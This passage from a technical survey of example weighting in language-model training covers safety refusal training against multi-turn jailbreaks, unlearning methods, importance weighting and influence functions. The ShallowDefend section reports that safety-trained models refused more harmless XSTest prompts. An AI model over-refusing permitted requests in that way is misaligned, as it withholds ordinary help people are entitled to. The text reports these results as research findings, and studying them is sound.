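General benchmark scores changed by about a point at most. Qwen-3 also reasoned about safety more often, with the number of safe responses containing such reasoning rising from 9 to 196 out of 384. These results show that training can change behaviour late in a response without much damage elsewhere. It remains unclear whether position caused the original weakness, because the remedy adds both harmful contexts and new penalties, and harmful contexts alone helped in the experiments by Lyu and colleagues.

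### Moving the decision

*ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write a short assessment of the user's intent, then a one-word decision to comply or refuse, and then its reply. This later approach doesn't try to spread safety training evenly over the response. Training uses GRPO on an equal mix of harmless conversations and ones in which a harmful request emerges over several turns. The reward is 1 if the final decision matches the known type of the conversation and a reply follows, and 0 otherwise.

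By Young's theorem, the expected gradient should persist up to the decision and then almost vanish, because the decision determines nearly all of the reward. The measured KL divergence from training roughly matches this. It was spread over the positions where the assessment would be, peaked near where the decision would be, and then faded. However, Ma and colleagues scored every model on the base model's ordinary reply, which contains no assessment or decision. The curve therefore shows how far into a response the models differ, but not which parts of the deliberation changed.

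Their experiments provide more direct evidence. Across five sets of multi-turn attacks, the base Llama-3.1-8B model responded safely 59.9 percent of the time. The new format raised this to 66.3 percent without training, and training raised it to 90.4 percent. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 46.1, 71.8 and 93.4 percent. The models also refused more harmless requests on XSTest, a benchmark of safe prompts that look dangerous. Refusals rose from 10.0 to 20.4 percent for Llama and from 7.2 to 26.4 percent for Qwen3.

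Most of the safety benefit in Ma and colleagues' training comes from the decision line. When they removed it and trained with a reward from an outside judge, safety fell on every test, and on human-written attacks it fell below that of the untouched model. Removing the assessment reduced safety much less. When they trained only the tokens up to the decision, the model became even more robust, though it also refused more harmless requests.

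They also replaced the model's deliberation with a fixed one to see what the decision controls. When the fixed deliberation ended in a decision to refuse, even the untrained models always replied safely. When it ended in a decision to comply, the untrained models became far less safe, but the trained models stayed much safer than them. The Llama model trained on the decision reward was almost as safe as it was with its own deliberation.

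This last result is hard to reconcile with the claim that late changes are irrelevant to safety. The reward hardly depended on the content of the reply, so the expected gradient on the reply's tokens was close to zero. Yet the model had become less likely to write a harmful reply, even after a decision to comply. Training on the decision may have changed the reply too, because both depend on the same parameters. Chance may also have contributed, because GRPO applies the same advantage to every token in a sampled response, and the resulting updates from the reply's tokens cancel only on average. When harmful text followed a decision to refuse, the protection against harmful replies lasted longer in Llama than in Qwen3, but it eventually faded in both.

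### Rewarding the reasoning as well as the answer

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changes the reward itself. It focuses on reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer and can reveal dangerous details in it even if they then refuse. Another model grades each response on four things: whether the reasoning identifies the risk, whether any part of the response is harmful, whether the reasoning and the answer agree, and whether the answer offers useful safe advice.

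With this reward, the score depends on more than the opening. A harmful detail in the middle of the reasoning lowers it, and so does an answer that contradicts the reasoning, so many more positions can have a gradient. Sun and colleagues report that KL divergence from the base model stays high throughout responses to harmful prompts and low on general ones. Young's warning implies that this divergence isn't enough to show deep alignment, and some of it may come from the new reasoning style the models learned in a short supervised stage before reinforcement learning.

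A comparison with ordinary GRPO is more informative. For that baseline, the reward was a single judgement of whether the response was safe. On a benchmark that scores reasoning and answers separately, a 7-billion-parameter model gave these results, in percent:

| Training | Safe answers | Sound safety reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8 | 24.6 |
| GRPO with one safety reward | 98.8 | 27.3 |
| Four separate rewards | 98.9 | 77.9 |

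Both methods made nearly all the answers safe, but the single reward hardly changed the reasoning. The rewards may not explain the whole gap, because the two methods also differ in their training data and in the supervised stage. However, removing only the reward for identifying risks lowered a combined score on this benchmark from 78.0 to 52.1, which supports the view that the rewards explain much of it.

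ShallowDefend and SAVeR² show that reinforcement learning doesn't have to concentrate its changes on the first few words, though neither refutes the theorem. ShallowDefend keeps a standard algorithm and moves the point at which the reward is settled, while SAVeR² adds rewards that later text can still affect. Developers can influence where the changes occur by choosing which tokens can still alter the reward.

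SAVeR² also tries to limit what safety training does to other abilities. At each step, the software computes one gradient for safety, g_s, and one for mathematics, programming and similar tasks, g_r. If their dot product is negative, a safety step would raise the loss on those tasks, so the software replaces the safety gradient with:

g_s − (g_s·g_r/‖g_r‖²) × g_r

This removes the part of the safety gradient that points against the other tasks. For example, if g_s is (2, −1) and g_r is (0, 1), the result is (2, 0). Sun and colleagues also prefer reasoning examples that conflict least with safety, which preserves more of the safety gradient.

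The paper says the method effectively eliminates the loss of reasoning ability, but its results don't quite support that. The 7-billion-parameter model's LiveCodeBench score fell from 39.8 to 33.7 percent, or ten fewer problems out of 166, though its mathematics scores held up. The method's guarantee applies only to small steps and to the tasks in the batch. Leaving out the projection lowered the MATH-500 score from 93.1 to 90.6 percent and the LiveCodeBench score by two problems, so the projection probably helps a little.

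### Prompts the model always refuses

A dangerous request that the model always refuses has no effect in group-based reinforcement learning if every refusal gets the same reward, just as a problem that it never solves has no effect. Even if the model refuses only 99 percent of the time, 85 percent of groups of 16 responses contain no failure to correct. Ma and colleagues chose groups of 16 to make mixed decisions more likely. Sun and colleagues discard the easiest prompts before training, though their four rewards can also differ from one refusal to another.

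This is a reasonable way to save computing time, but the requests the model refuses most reliably then get little or no further reinforcement. If training on other data weakens those refusals, the gradient returns only after the model has started to fail on them, and only if the prompts are still in the training set.

### Gradient ascent pushes hardest on forgotten text

Developers sometimes want a model to lose dangerous or private knowledge, not just refuse to share it. Machine unlearning aims to do this without retraining the model from scratch. It starts with a forget set of text to remove and usually a retain set of other text that the model should still handle well.

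The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training and raises the cross-entropy loss on the forget set. The weight of each token is still 1 − p, so a token that the model predicts with a probability of 0.99 has a weight of only 0.01. As the model forgets the token, the weight grows, reaching 0.99 when the probability has fallen to 0.01. Ideally the weight would shrink as the model succeeds, as it does in ordinary training, but in gradient ascent it grows. The log-probability also has no lower limit, so the training has no natural stopping point.

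*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tests gradient ascent on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model is fine-tuned on the biographies of 200 invented authors and then made to forget some of them. The model's general ability soon fell to almost nothing and it began to write gibberish, which the paper calls catastrophic collapse. Forgetting improved briefly and then got worse too, because the goal is a model that behaves as if it had never seen those biographies. Such a model would still give their words some probability, so pushing the probability ever lower eventually moves the model away from the goal.

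### NPO's weight fades

Zhang and colleagues propose negative preference optimization (NPO), which is DPO without the chosen response. Let r be the current model's probability of a text divided by the original model's. The loss is (2/β) log(1 + r^β), and its derivative with respect to the text's log-probability gives the weight:

w = 2r^β/(1 + r^β)

This is twice DPO's weight, with a margin of −β log r. The last ratio in the table is roughly that of a 100-token text whose tokens have each become half as likely.

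| Ratio r | Gradient ascent | NPO, β = 1 | NPO, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.77 |
| 10⁻³⁰ | 1 | about 0 | 0.002 |

These weights apply to the whole text and are then multiplied by each token's own factor of 1 − p. NPO is the same as gradient ascent at the first step, and remains so throughout training in the limit as β approaches zero. With a larger β, the weight shrinks as the text becomes less likely. Zhang and colleagues prove that NPO moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent. Combined with ordinary training on the retain set, it gave reasonable results on TOFU even when the model had to forget half of the data, while earlier methods struggled with a tenth. However, NPO still has no built-in stopping point, because the weight never reaches zero.

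Training on the retain set does little to counter the damage from unlearning until that damage has begun. While the model still predicts the retained text well, those tokens have small weights, which grow only as its predictions get worse. By then, the forgotten tokens have weights near their maximum under gradient ascent. Under NPO, their weights fade, which gives training on the retain set a better chance of restoring what the model has lost.

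### What the reference model hides

*Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposes SimNPO, a variant of NPO that addresses a weakness in using the original model as a reference. Every ratio starts at 1, so every text initially has the same weight, no matter how well the model has memorised it. After that, the weight depends on how much the text's probability has changed, not on how high it still is.

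Suppose the forget set has two 100-token texts, and the model gives their tokens geometric mean probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. With β = 0.1, NPO's weight on either text drops to 0.1 once the text's log-probability has fallen by 29 nats, which brings the means down to 0.67 and 0.22. NPO then does little to lower the first text's probability further, although its mean is still more than twice what the second text's was at the start. DPO has the same problem with preference pairs whose margin has improved on the reference but where the model still gives the rejected response the higher probability.

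SimNPO removes the reference model and uses the average log-probability per token, as SimPO does for preference pairs. If q is the geometric average of the token probabilities, the weight in its simplest form is 2q^β/(1 + q^β), divided by the length of the text. With β = 2, the two texts start with weights of 0.90 and 0.17 before the division by length. The better-remembered text now gets more than five times the weight of the other, and it keeps most of that weight until its tokens have become unlikely.

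### Measuring the damage to other text

*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measures how much unlearning one text harms another, which a weight profile can't show. Its measure, the G-effect, is the dot product of the unlearning objective's gradient and the gradient of the model's loss on a chosen set of text. A negative value means that an unlearning step raises that loss. Developers want a strongly negative value on the forget set and a value of zero or more on the retained text. SAVeR² uses the same test to detect conflict between safety and reasoning.

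In one test of the G-effect, Llama-2-7B was trained to forget 5 percent of the TOFU authors in about 60 steps. With gradient ascent, the G-effect on the forget set fell from about zero to −350,000. To first order, a single step of plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ would then raise the loss by 3.5, making each token about 33 times less likely. The G-effect on retained text fell similarly, so the model was losing other knowledge about as fast as the knowledge it was meant to forget.

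The slow start and sudden fall fit the growing weight of 1 − p. The worst values came between steps 20 and 40, and later ones were close to zero. The G-effect measures the damage from each step, so the earlier damage remained even when later values were close to zero. Early layers were affected more than middle and late ones, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a loss of general knowledge.

The collapse happens because the weight on a token stays near 1 long after the model has forgotten it. The collapse has been blamed on a factor of 1/p in the gradient, which grows without limit as the token becomes unlikely, but this factor largely cancels at the logits, as does the inverse factor in the derivation of Dynamic Fine-Tuning.

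Wang and colleagues' remedy works for either explanation. It multiplies each token's loss by p^α, treated as a constant, which changes the weight to p^α(1 − p). With α = 1, this is the Dynamic Fine-Tuning profile with the sign reversed. The low weight on unlikely tokens is a drawback when a model has to learn unfamiliar material, but here it stops the model from continuing to unlearn what it has already forgotten. In the experiment, the harm to retained text became much smaller than the effect on the forget set. Wang and colleagues compare the change to stopping early, and find that even ordinary gradient ascent can do more good than harm if it stops in time.

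All of these weights depend on the exact wording in the forget set. A weight near zero means the model is unlikely to write that text, but it may still give the same fact in other words or in answer to a different question. Lowering the probability of a sentence also raises the probability of other text, as in the squeezing effect, and some of that text may be a close paraphrase. To learn whether dangerous knowledge is gone, developers have to test with questions and wordings outside the forget set.

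## Do example weights still matter once a model fits its data?

A large network can often fit every example in its training set. If it reaches the same solution whatever the weights, then the weights have changed only the order in which it learned the examples. This is the most serious objection to analysing objectives through their example weights, and it has good support from experiments on image classifiers.

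Those experiments use fixed weights, multipliers that a developer chooses before training. Developers usually use them for importance weighting, which gives more weight to kinds of examples that are rarer in the training data than in the data the model will be used on. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) lists uses including handling shifts in the data, handling label noise and improving fairness between groups.

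### How fixed weights fade

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a network to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images of each. They reduced the weight of one class or the other, with ratios from 256:1 to 1:256, and trained for 1,000 epochs. Early in training, the ratio strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. By the end, the ratio had no clear effect on that number.

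They also compared the labels that the 17 weightings produced, taking a majority vote over nine networks for each. On average, 82 percent of the weightings agreed on a test image. Networks trained with the same weighting but different random seeds agreed 78 percent of the time. Voting removes some of the random variation, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they make a large effect of the example weights unlikely.

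The effect of the weights faded slowly. When Byrd and Lipton used extreme weights to train BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases, its predictions took over 100 epochs to settle. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four. On the image task, the effect also faded under the Adam optimiser. It faded when 5 percent of the labels were wrong too, because the network could also fit the wrong labels.

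Removing images from one class made the network favour the other, and giving the smaller class extra weight didn't correct this. So discarding difficult preference pairs, as Selective DPO does, may have a more lasting effect than giving them a small weight.

### Two pairs with very different weights

A small example shows why the weights' effect fades. Suppose a model's two parameters are its margins on preference pairs A and B, and both start at zero. We multiply A's logistic loss by 1,000 and leave B's unchanged. Gradient descent then raises each margin m at a rate equal to the pair's fixed weight times σ(−m). With small gradient steps, m + e^m − 1 equals the fixed weight times the training time, which is the number of steps times the learning rate. The last column gives the margin on a test pair C, which is twice B's margin minus A's.

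| Training time | Margin on A | Margin on B | Push on A | Push on B | Margin on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 500 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 6.9 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.39 | −6.0 |
| 1,000 | 13.8 | 6.9 | 0.001 | 0.001 | −0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 20.7 | 13.8 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | +6.9 |

A's margin grows faster, which shrinks its logistic weight until the two pushes are equal. A's margin then stays ahead by about 6.9, the natural logarithm of 1,000, while both margins keep growing, so their ratio tends to 1. The model ranks C wrongly until just after time 1,000, whereas with equal weights it would have ranked C correctly from the first step.

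The maximum-margin solution, which makes the smallest margin as large as possible for parameters of a given length, has equal margins here. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, explain why weights don't affect this solution. Giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times, and extra copies of a point don't move the maximum-margin boundary.

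Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, prove that a linear model approaches this solution for any positive weights within fixed bounds, provided that the data are separable, meaning that some setting of the parameters classifies every example correctly. They prove a similar result for some neural networks with a very weak penalty on the size of the parameters. But their bound on the remaining distance shrinks only as 1/log t, where t is the number of steps, so halving its value at 1,000 steps would take a million steps in total.

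A stronger penalty on parameter size preserves part of the weights' effect because it stops the margins from growing. If we add a squared penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 to the example, the margins settle at 9.3 and 3.4, and the model never ranks C correctly. Byrd and Lipton found that such a penalty restored some of the effect in their networks, while dropout, which doesn't limit parameter size, did not. This made them uneasy because the weights' influence then depends on a seemingly unrelated setting.

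### Losses with heavier tails

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues attribute the fading effect of example weights to the shape of the loss at large margins. Under logistic loss, the gradient weight falls roughly as e^(−m), where m is the margin, so a margin lead of 6.9 cancels a 1,000-fold difference in example weights, however large the margins are. They propose a loss with a polynomial tail instead. If the loss falls as 1/m, the gradient weight falls as 1/m², and the margins in the example keep a ratio of 10 to 1, the cube root of 1,000. Test pair C then stays misranked permanently. The cube root also explains why their theory recommends weighting the rarer of two classes by the cube of the imbalance ratio.

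They tested this on cats and dogs, with ten times as many cats as dogs, and on celebrity photographs in which hair colour was linked to gender. The table gives percent accuracy on balanced test sets, averaged over ten runs. The stronger weights are the ordinary ones raised to the power 1.5 for the cats and dogs and 2 for the celebrities.

| Loss | Weights | Training | Cats and dogs | Hair colour |
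|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | None | To the end | 60.5 | 79.6 |
| Cross-entropy | Ordinary | To the end | 57.8 | 79.3 |
| Cross-entropy | Ordinary | Stopped early | 62.5 | 84.9 |
| Polynomial | None | To the end | 56.4 | 78.5 |
| Polynomial | Ordinary | To the end | 60.4 | 80.7 |
| Polynomial | Stronger | To the end | 63.0 | 82.7 |

Weighting didn't help when models were trained to the end with cross-entropy. With the polynomial loss, the stronger weights added 6.6 and 4.2 points of accuracy. But the unweighted polynomial loss was less accurate than unweighted cross-entropy, so the improvement over unweighted cross-entropy was only about 3 points. Weighted cross-entropy with early stopping did about as well as the weighted polynomial loss on the animals and better on the photographs, which suggests that a developer who stops training early enough can keep using cross-entropy.

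### What weights do before the limit

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, studied the early phase of training. They trained a small network on four kinds of handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10 each. Without weights, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40, common digits from rare ones by step 150, and the two rare digits apart by step 183. With weights inversely proportional to class size, it learned all these distinctions by about step 70.

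The explanation comes from a simplified model with a squared loss, which learns each distinction at a speed that depends on how much data supports it. If common classes have R times as many examples as rare ones, the delay between learning the first and last distinctions is √R − 1 times the time taken to learn the first. This ratio is 9 for R = 100. Weighting examples by the inverse square root of class size reduces it to 0.29, and with these weights it never exceeds 0.41 at any imbalance. The model reaches the same end point with or without weights.

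The "early" phase can last for many epochs. The digit experiment had only 220 training images in batches of 64, so step 183 came after roughly 50 passes through the data.

Xu and colleagues add that the choice of weights affects how fast the model converges to the maximum-margin solution. Their bound on the distance from that solution is smaller when the largest weights go to the examples nearest the boundary. Such weights sped up training in their tests on small synthetic datasets, though a smaller bound doesn't guarantee faster training. They also derive a bound on test error when the test data differ from the training data. Weights can lower this bound by giving larger margins to the training examples that are most typical of the test data.

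### Fixed weights and weights that the model sets

In DPO and most of its variants, an example's weight depends on the model's current output, so changing the weight profile changes the loss. By the same theory, the solution that training approaches depends on the profile at large positive margins. The weights in DPO, SimPO, KTO and FocalPO all fall roughly as e^(−m) when the margin m is large and positive. Apart from their different definitions of the margin, these methods should tend towards the same solution if the model fits every pair. But a model may never fit its confident errors if the profile gives them little weight, as happened when training with absolute error failed on CIFAR-100.

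Giving stronger preferences a larger offset changes the weight to σ(δ − m). Once the margin is large, this acts like a fixed multiplier of e^δ, so its effect should also fade. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues make the same point about adding constants to a classifier's logits. But after the network had fitted the training data, the best correction of this kind reached 66.9 percent on their cat and dog images, compared with 60.5 percent for plain cross-entropy. Such a correction can still help because a network can fit all its data while remaining far from the theoretical limit in which the effect disappears.

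*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that replacing the logistic loss with one that has a finite target margin changes what happens on separable data. The margins stop growing, but this doesn't bring back the effect of fixed weights. For example, if every pair can reach IPO's target, every gradient weight is zero at that target and stays zero when multiplied by a fixed weight.

Fine-tuning experiments show that it matters in practice whether weights are fixed or change during training. Wang, Salzmann and colleagues found that a frozen multiplier did better than the changing one in Dynamic Fine-Tuning. The changing multiplier drifted mostly at the start of training. But performance dropped substantially when they took the frozen multiplier from a copy of the model already fine-tuned on 2,000 examples.

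### Does preference tuning reach the late phase?

Preference tuning often runs for a single epoch at a small learning rate, so each pair gets only one step. In the two-pair example, the effect of the weights fades because B keeps getting steps after A's gradient has shrunk. With one small step each, A's margin would move 1,000 times as far as B's, and no later steps would close the gap. Similar pairs can act as repeats of each other, but a short run will probably still end while fixed weights matter.

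The closest measurement comes from Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*. Using a linear approximation of the network, they show that DPO on separable pairs tends towards the maximum-margin solution. They then trained two models on 1,000 UltraFeedback pairs and summed each pair's DPO weight over the run. The table gives the percentage of the total weight that went to the most heavily weighted tenth of pairs, which would be 10 if all pairs had equal weight.

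| Model | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs | After 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 11.8 | 41.8 | 52.5 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 11.2 | 39.9 | 43.8 |

After one epoch, training had hardly begun to concentrate on the pairs that remain difficult. This supports the view that one-epoch runs end early, but it also means that DPO's own weights barely differed between pairs. In so short a run, a multiplier chosen by the developer could matter more than the shape of DPO's curve. An epoch on a dataset 60 times as large has far more steps, so the shift toward difficult pairs may come within the first epoch.

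Preference data may also not be separable. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) trained GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B with DPO on data with conflicting preferences, and the margins on minority preferences stayed negative and kept falling. Xu and colleagues show that weights still matter for the part of the data that a linear model can't separate. For example, when raters split 60 to 40, doubling the weight of the minority votes moves the margin at which the votes balance from 0.41 to −0.29, which reverses the preference no matter how long training lasts.

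The claim that fixed weights have a lasting effect in ordinary preference tuning is still an inference. A direct test would be to train a language model on the same pairs with several sets of fixed weights, then compare the results after one epoch and again after the model had fitted all the pairs. Nobody appears to have published such a test. For supervised fine-tuning, *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting* (2025) compared two ways of weighting examples for Gemma 2 2B. Weighting whole answers let the model learn school mathematics, while weighting individual tokens largely prevented it. This shows that weights matter in a practical run, but not whether the difference would last through much longer training.

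### Long reinforcement-learning runs

In reinforcement learning, the model keeps writing new answers, so it never has a fixed set of answers to fit, though the prompts do repeat. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used over 400,000 GPU-hours to study which choices affect the final pass rate and which only affect how fast a model reaches it. Most runs trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 53,000 mathematics problems, and the researchers fitted a curve to each run to estimate its maximum pass rate.

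One almost direct test of prompt weights compared dividing the advantages by each prompt's standard deviation, as GRPO does, dividing them by the standard deviation of the whole batch, and leaving them undivided, as Dr. GRPO does. All three gave similar results, which favours the objection, at least for moderate changes in weight. But permanently removing problems once the model solved them in at least 90 percent of its attempts raised the performance ceiling, so here too, dropping examples had a more lasting effect than reweighting them.

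But when they combined the best choices and then reversed them one at a time, most runs reached a similar ceiling and differed mainly in efficiency. Three identical runs gave ceilings within about 0.02 of each other, so small differences mean little. None of these tests favoured hard prompts as strongly as MaxRL does.

### What Adam and gradient clipping do to the weights

The optimiser also affects how much the weights change the parameter updates. Adam largely cancels a factor common to all the weights, as it does with β in DPO. This takes time because Adam relies on a running average of squared gradients that typically covers about 1,000 steps. Plain gradient descent doesn't cancel the factor, and Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, who used it, had to rescale their weights to keep training stable.

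Relative weights within a batch mostly still matter under Adam, because they change the direction of the combined gradient. Zhao and Thrampoulidis used Adam, and their weights still had a strong effect. This depends on examples sharing parameters. In the two-pair example, Adam would rescale each pair's parameter separately, so A and B would take equal first steps despite the factor of 1,000. Examples share parameters much more in real networks, but perhaps not evenly. Sasaki and Sato found that over 90 percent of the entries in a typical DPO pair's gradient were close to zero.

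Suppose gradient clipping limits the length of a batch's average gradient to 1, and one example in a batch of eight has a gradient of length 40 while the others are tiny. The average has a length of about 5, so clipping divides it by about 5. This limits the damage from the extreme example, but it also shrinks the contributions of the other seven by the same factor.

Clipping can also make the overall scale of the loss matter under Adam. If a developer multiplies the loss by a large constant, the gradient of nearly every batch may exceed the clipping limit. Clipping then shrinks these gradients to the same length, whether a batch is full of errors or of already-learned examples, which removes much of the difference in weight between batches.

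## What do training-time weights show that a final evaluation misses?

A final score, such as a win rate, measures how a model behaves on the test prompts, but not how much of the training went into fitting wrong labels or which examples had stopped influencing the training. A log of example weights can show some of this, especially in one-epoch runs, where differences in weight have had little time to fade.

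### Keeping the log

For DPO, the accounting takes five steps:

1. Before training, tag each pair with facts that the model can't supply, such as its source, whether the prompt is safety-relevant and how the raters voted. To identify some mislabelled pairs, have careful raters check a random sample, or reverse a few labels on purpose.
2. At each training step, record the pair's identifier and the log-probabilities of both responses under the current and reference models. Keeping the two responses separate also exposes likelihood displacement, which the margin hides.
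3. Compute the margin m and the weight σ(−m), and multiply by any fixed weight the developer has chosen.
4. Multiply by the learning rate at that step, add up the results for each group of pairs, and divide by the total. A group with 5 percent of the pairs and 15 percent of the weight counts three times as much as an average group of its size.
5. Repeat this for successive stretches of the run.

The log has to include each token's probability for supervised fine-tuning, and the number of right answers in each group of samples for reinforcement learning. Pairs move in and out of the "already learned" group as their margins change, while the other groups keep the same pairs.

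In a one-epoch run, each pair appears once, so early and late shares come from different pairs. Developers can avoid this by choosing a few thousand pairs in advance and recomputing their margins at every checkpoint.

*Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) gives a reason to record an outside quality score along with the weights. It points out that selecting pairs with a large gap in outside scores often conflicts with selecting pairs with a small implicit margin, which in DPO means a high weight. When both the gap and the margin are large, the model may already rank the two responses as the label does, so further training on the pair would change little.

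### Effective sample size

A single number can summarise how unevenly an objective spreads its weight. The effective sample size is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights:

(Σw)² / Σw²

The effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. It equals n when n examples have equal weights, and 1 when one example has all the weight. For the four preference pairs used throughout, the DPO weights are 0.018, 0.50, 0.88 and 0.998. They sum to 2.40 and their squares sum to 2.02, so the effective sample size is 2.40²/2.02, or about 2.8.

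A low effective sample size means that a few pairs determine most of the update, which makes the update noisier, but it doesn't show which pairs they are. DPO and WPO both have an effective sample size of 2.8 on this example, yet DPO gives the confidently wrong pair 42 percent of the weight and WPO gives it 26 percent, so the group shares are more informative.

### What the log costs

Recording the weights takes almost no extra computation, because the software already computes the margin to get the loss and each weight needs only one more evaluation of the logistic function. Full gradient norms take much more computation, because training software normally adds the gradients of a batch together without keeping each example's gradient.

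In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained only a small set of added parameters in an 8-billion-parameter reward model, yet each pair's gradient still took up 160 megabytes, or 16 terabytes for 100,000 pairs. They compressed each gradient to 256 kilobytes by shuffling its entries, giving them random signs and summing them in bins, which roughly preserves dot products. Processing 100,000 pairs took 11.1 hours, after which comparing the gradients took 92 seconds.

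Some estimates don't require computing individual gradients. For a reward model's final layer, the gradient norm is the weight times the distance between the two responses' representations, and the forward pass computes both. *Concept Influence* tests ways to trace a behaviour to training data that use less compute, and finds that they match influence functions in many settings.

### Two runs with the same win rate

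Suppose a dataset has 90 correctly labelled chat pairs and 10 pairs about medicine doses whose labels are reversed. The margin is the model's log-odds of giving the labelled answer rather than the other one. It starts at 0 for the chat pairs and at −4 for the medicine pairs, where the model favours the correct answer over the labelled one.

Run A uses the logistic weight 1 − p, and run B uses p(1 − p). Each pair's margin moves separately, in small steps. Both runs stop when the chat margins reach 2.

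| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred answers on chat prompts | 88% | 88% |
| Share of total weight on mislabelled pairs | 22% | 1% |
| Final margin on mislabelled pairs | +1.2 | −3.8 |
| Wrong answers on medicine doses | 76% | 2% |

An evaluation on chat prompts can't distinguish the two models, but run A has learned to give wrong doses. The weight log would have shown the problem during training to someone who knew the labels were wrong. If the labels had been right and the starting model wrong, the same weights would mean that run A corrected a dangerous error and the other run left it in place.

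### Real models with similar scores

Comparable results exist for real models, though not with matched scores and logged weights. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on UltraFeedback with six objectives. With five of the six, Qwen3-4B scored between 7.28 and 7.39 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a conversation test.

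The models' internal states differed more than their MT-Bench scores. Sinha and colleagues trained simple classifiers on those states to tell chosen from rejected responses. KTO and GRPO generally made the two easier to tell apart, while DPO made it harder on Qwen and Llama. But Qwen scored 7.35 before any of this training, so the similar scores may only mean that the benchmark is barely sensitive to it. They suggest that KTO's result comes from stronger gradients on undesirable responses, but they didn't measure the gradient weights.

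*How to train your model organism* (2026) compares models that developers have trained to show a particular behaviour. Pairs of models with similar rates of the behaviour had very different chat abilities, depending on the training method. A second evaluation was enough to find that difference, as it was in the earlier comparison between a single safety reward and four separate ones. Training-time weights are most useful for finding out why such a difference arose, or for noticing it before training ends.

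### Does a high weight mean a useful example?

An influence function estimates how the loss on a validation set would change if one training example had slightly more weight. Min and colleagues use the standard formula for preference data:

influence = −∇L_val · H⁻¹∇L_pair

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which accounts for how the other examples would counteract the change. A positive value means that extra weight on the pair would raise the validation loss.

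*Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) leaves out the Hessian and reverses the sign, so that helpful pairs score high. For DPO, its measure is β times the example weight times a dot product. The dot product compares the direction the pair pushes the model with the average direction the validation pairs push it. The weight scales the influence, and the sign of the dot product determines whether it helps or harms.

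In their experiments, pairs with higher weights tended to have a less helpful influence. They trained two small models with DPO on 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs, then measured each pair's margin and influence. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the rank correlation between margin and influence was 0.66. Since the weight falls as the margin rises, the rank correlation between weight and influence was −0.66. The pairs that still had high weights after training were probably often mislabelled or too hard for the model.

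Next, they split the pairs into three equal groups by influence and continued training on each. Training on the least helpful group raised the test loss. The most helpful group lowered it at first, but it then rose again, which they interpret as overfitting to the validation set. Only the middle group lowered it steadily.

Computing these influences for the Llama model took about ten hours on one high-end GPU, so Zhang and colleagues developed a faster rule that needs only forward passes and took five minutes. It keeps pairs with a moderate margin and a moderate difference in loss between the current model and one trained on the validation set. Llama-3.1-8B had a win rate of 84.0 percent against the starting model when trained on the 64 percent of pairs the rule kept, compared with 77.6 percent when trained on all the pairs and 64.3 percent when trained on the discarded ones.

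### Influence as a detector of bad labels

Min and colleagues ran a test that comes close to comparing weight and influence directly. They took 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data, reversed 6.6 percent of the labels to favour longer responses, and then tried to find the reversed pairs. One of their baselines was the reward model's confidence in the label, which ranks pairs in exactly the opposite order to the example weight.

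On a measure where a perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5, influence scored 0.80, compared with about 0.6 for the baselines that gave each pair a score. With labels reversed to favour flattering responses instead, influence scored 0.71. Human checkers found 47 wrong labels among the 100 unaltered pairs that influence ranked as most harmful, compared with 13 in a random 100.

Much of this advantage comes from the validation set, which Min and colleagues built from concise, helpful responses to expose a bias towards length. With validation pairs from a different dataset, the score fell to 0.62, hardly better than the baselines. How well influence separates bad labels from hard examples therefore depends on how well the validation data represent what the developer wants. The set can be small, though, since 50 pairs were enough for accurate detection.

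Finding bad pairs doesn't always improve a model much. In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) removed the most harmful tenth of about 8,500 summary comparisons and retrained a 1-billion-parameter reward model. Accuracy rose by at most 1.5 percent, which was not statistically significant on 1,000 test pairs.

### Patterning: choosing weights from their measured effects

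Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) work in the opposite direction in *Patterning in Practice*, starting from a desired change in a reward model's behaviour and calculating which training weights should produce it. They target reward models' tendency to prefer long, heavily formatted responses.

RM-Bench measures style bias using three versions of every response: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. In the Easy split the correct response has the richer style, in the Normal split the styles match, and in the Hard split the wrong response has the richer style. A model that relies on style does well on Easy and badly on Hard. Gemma 2 9B, trained on 74,508 preference pairs from the Skywork dataset, scored 87.6 percent on Easy and 42.4 percent on Hard.

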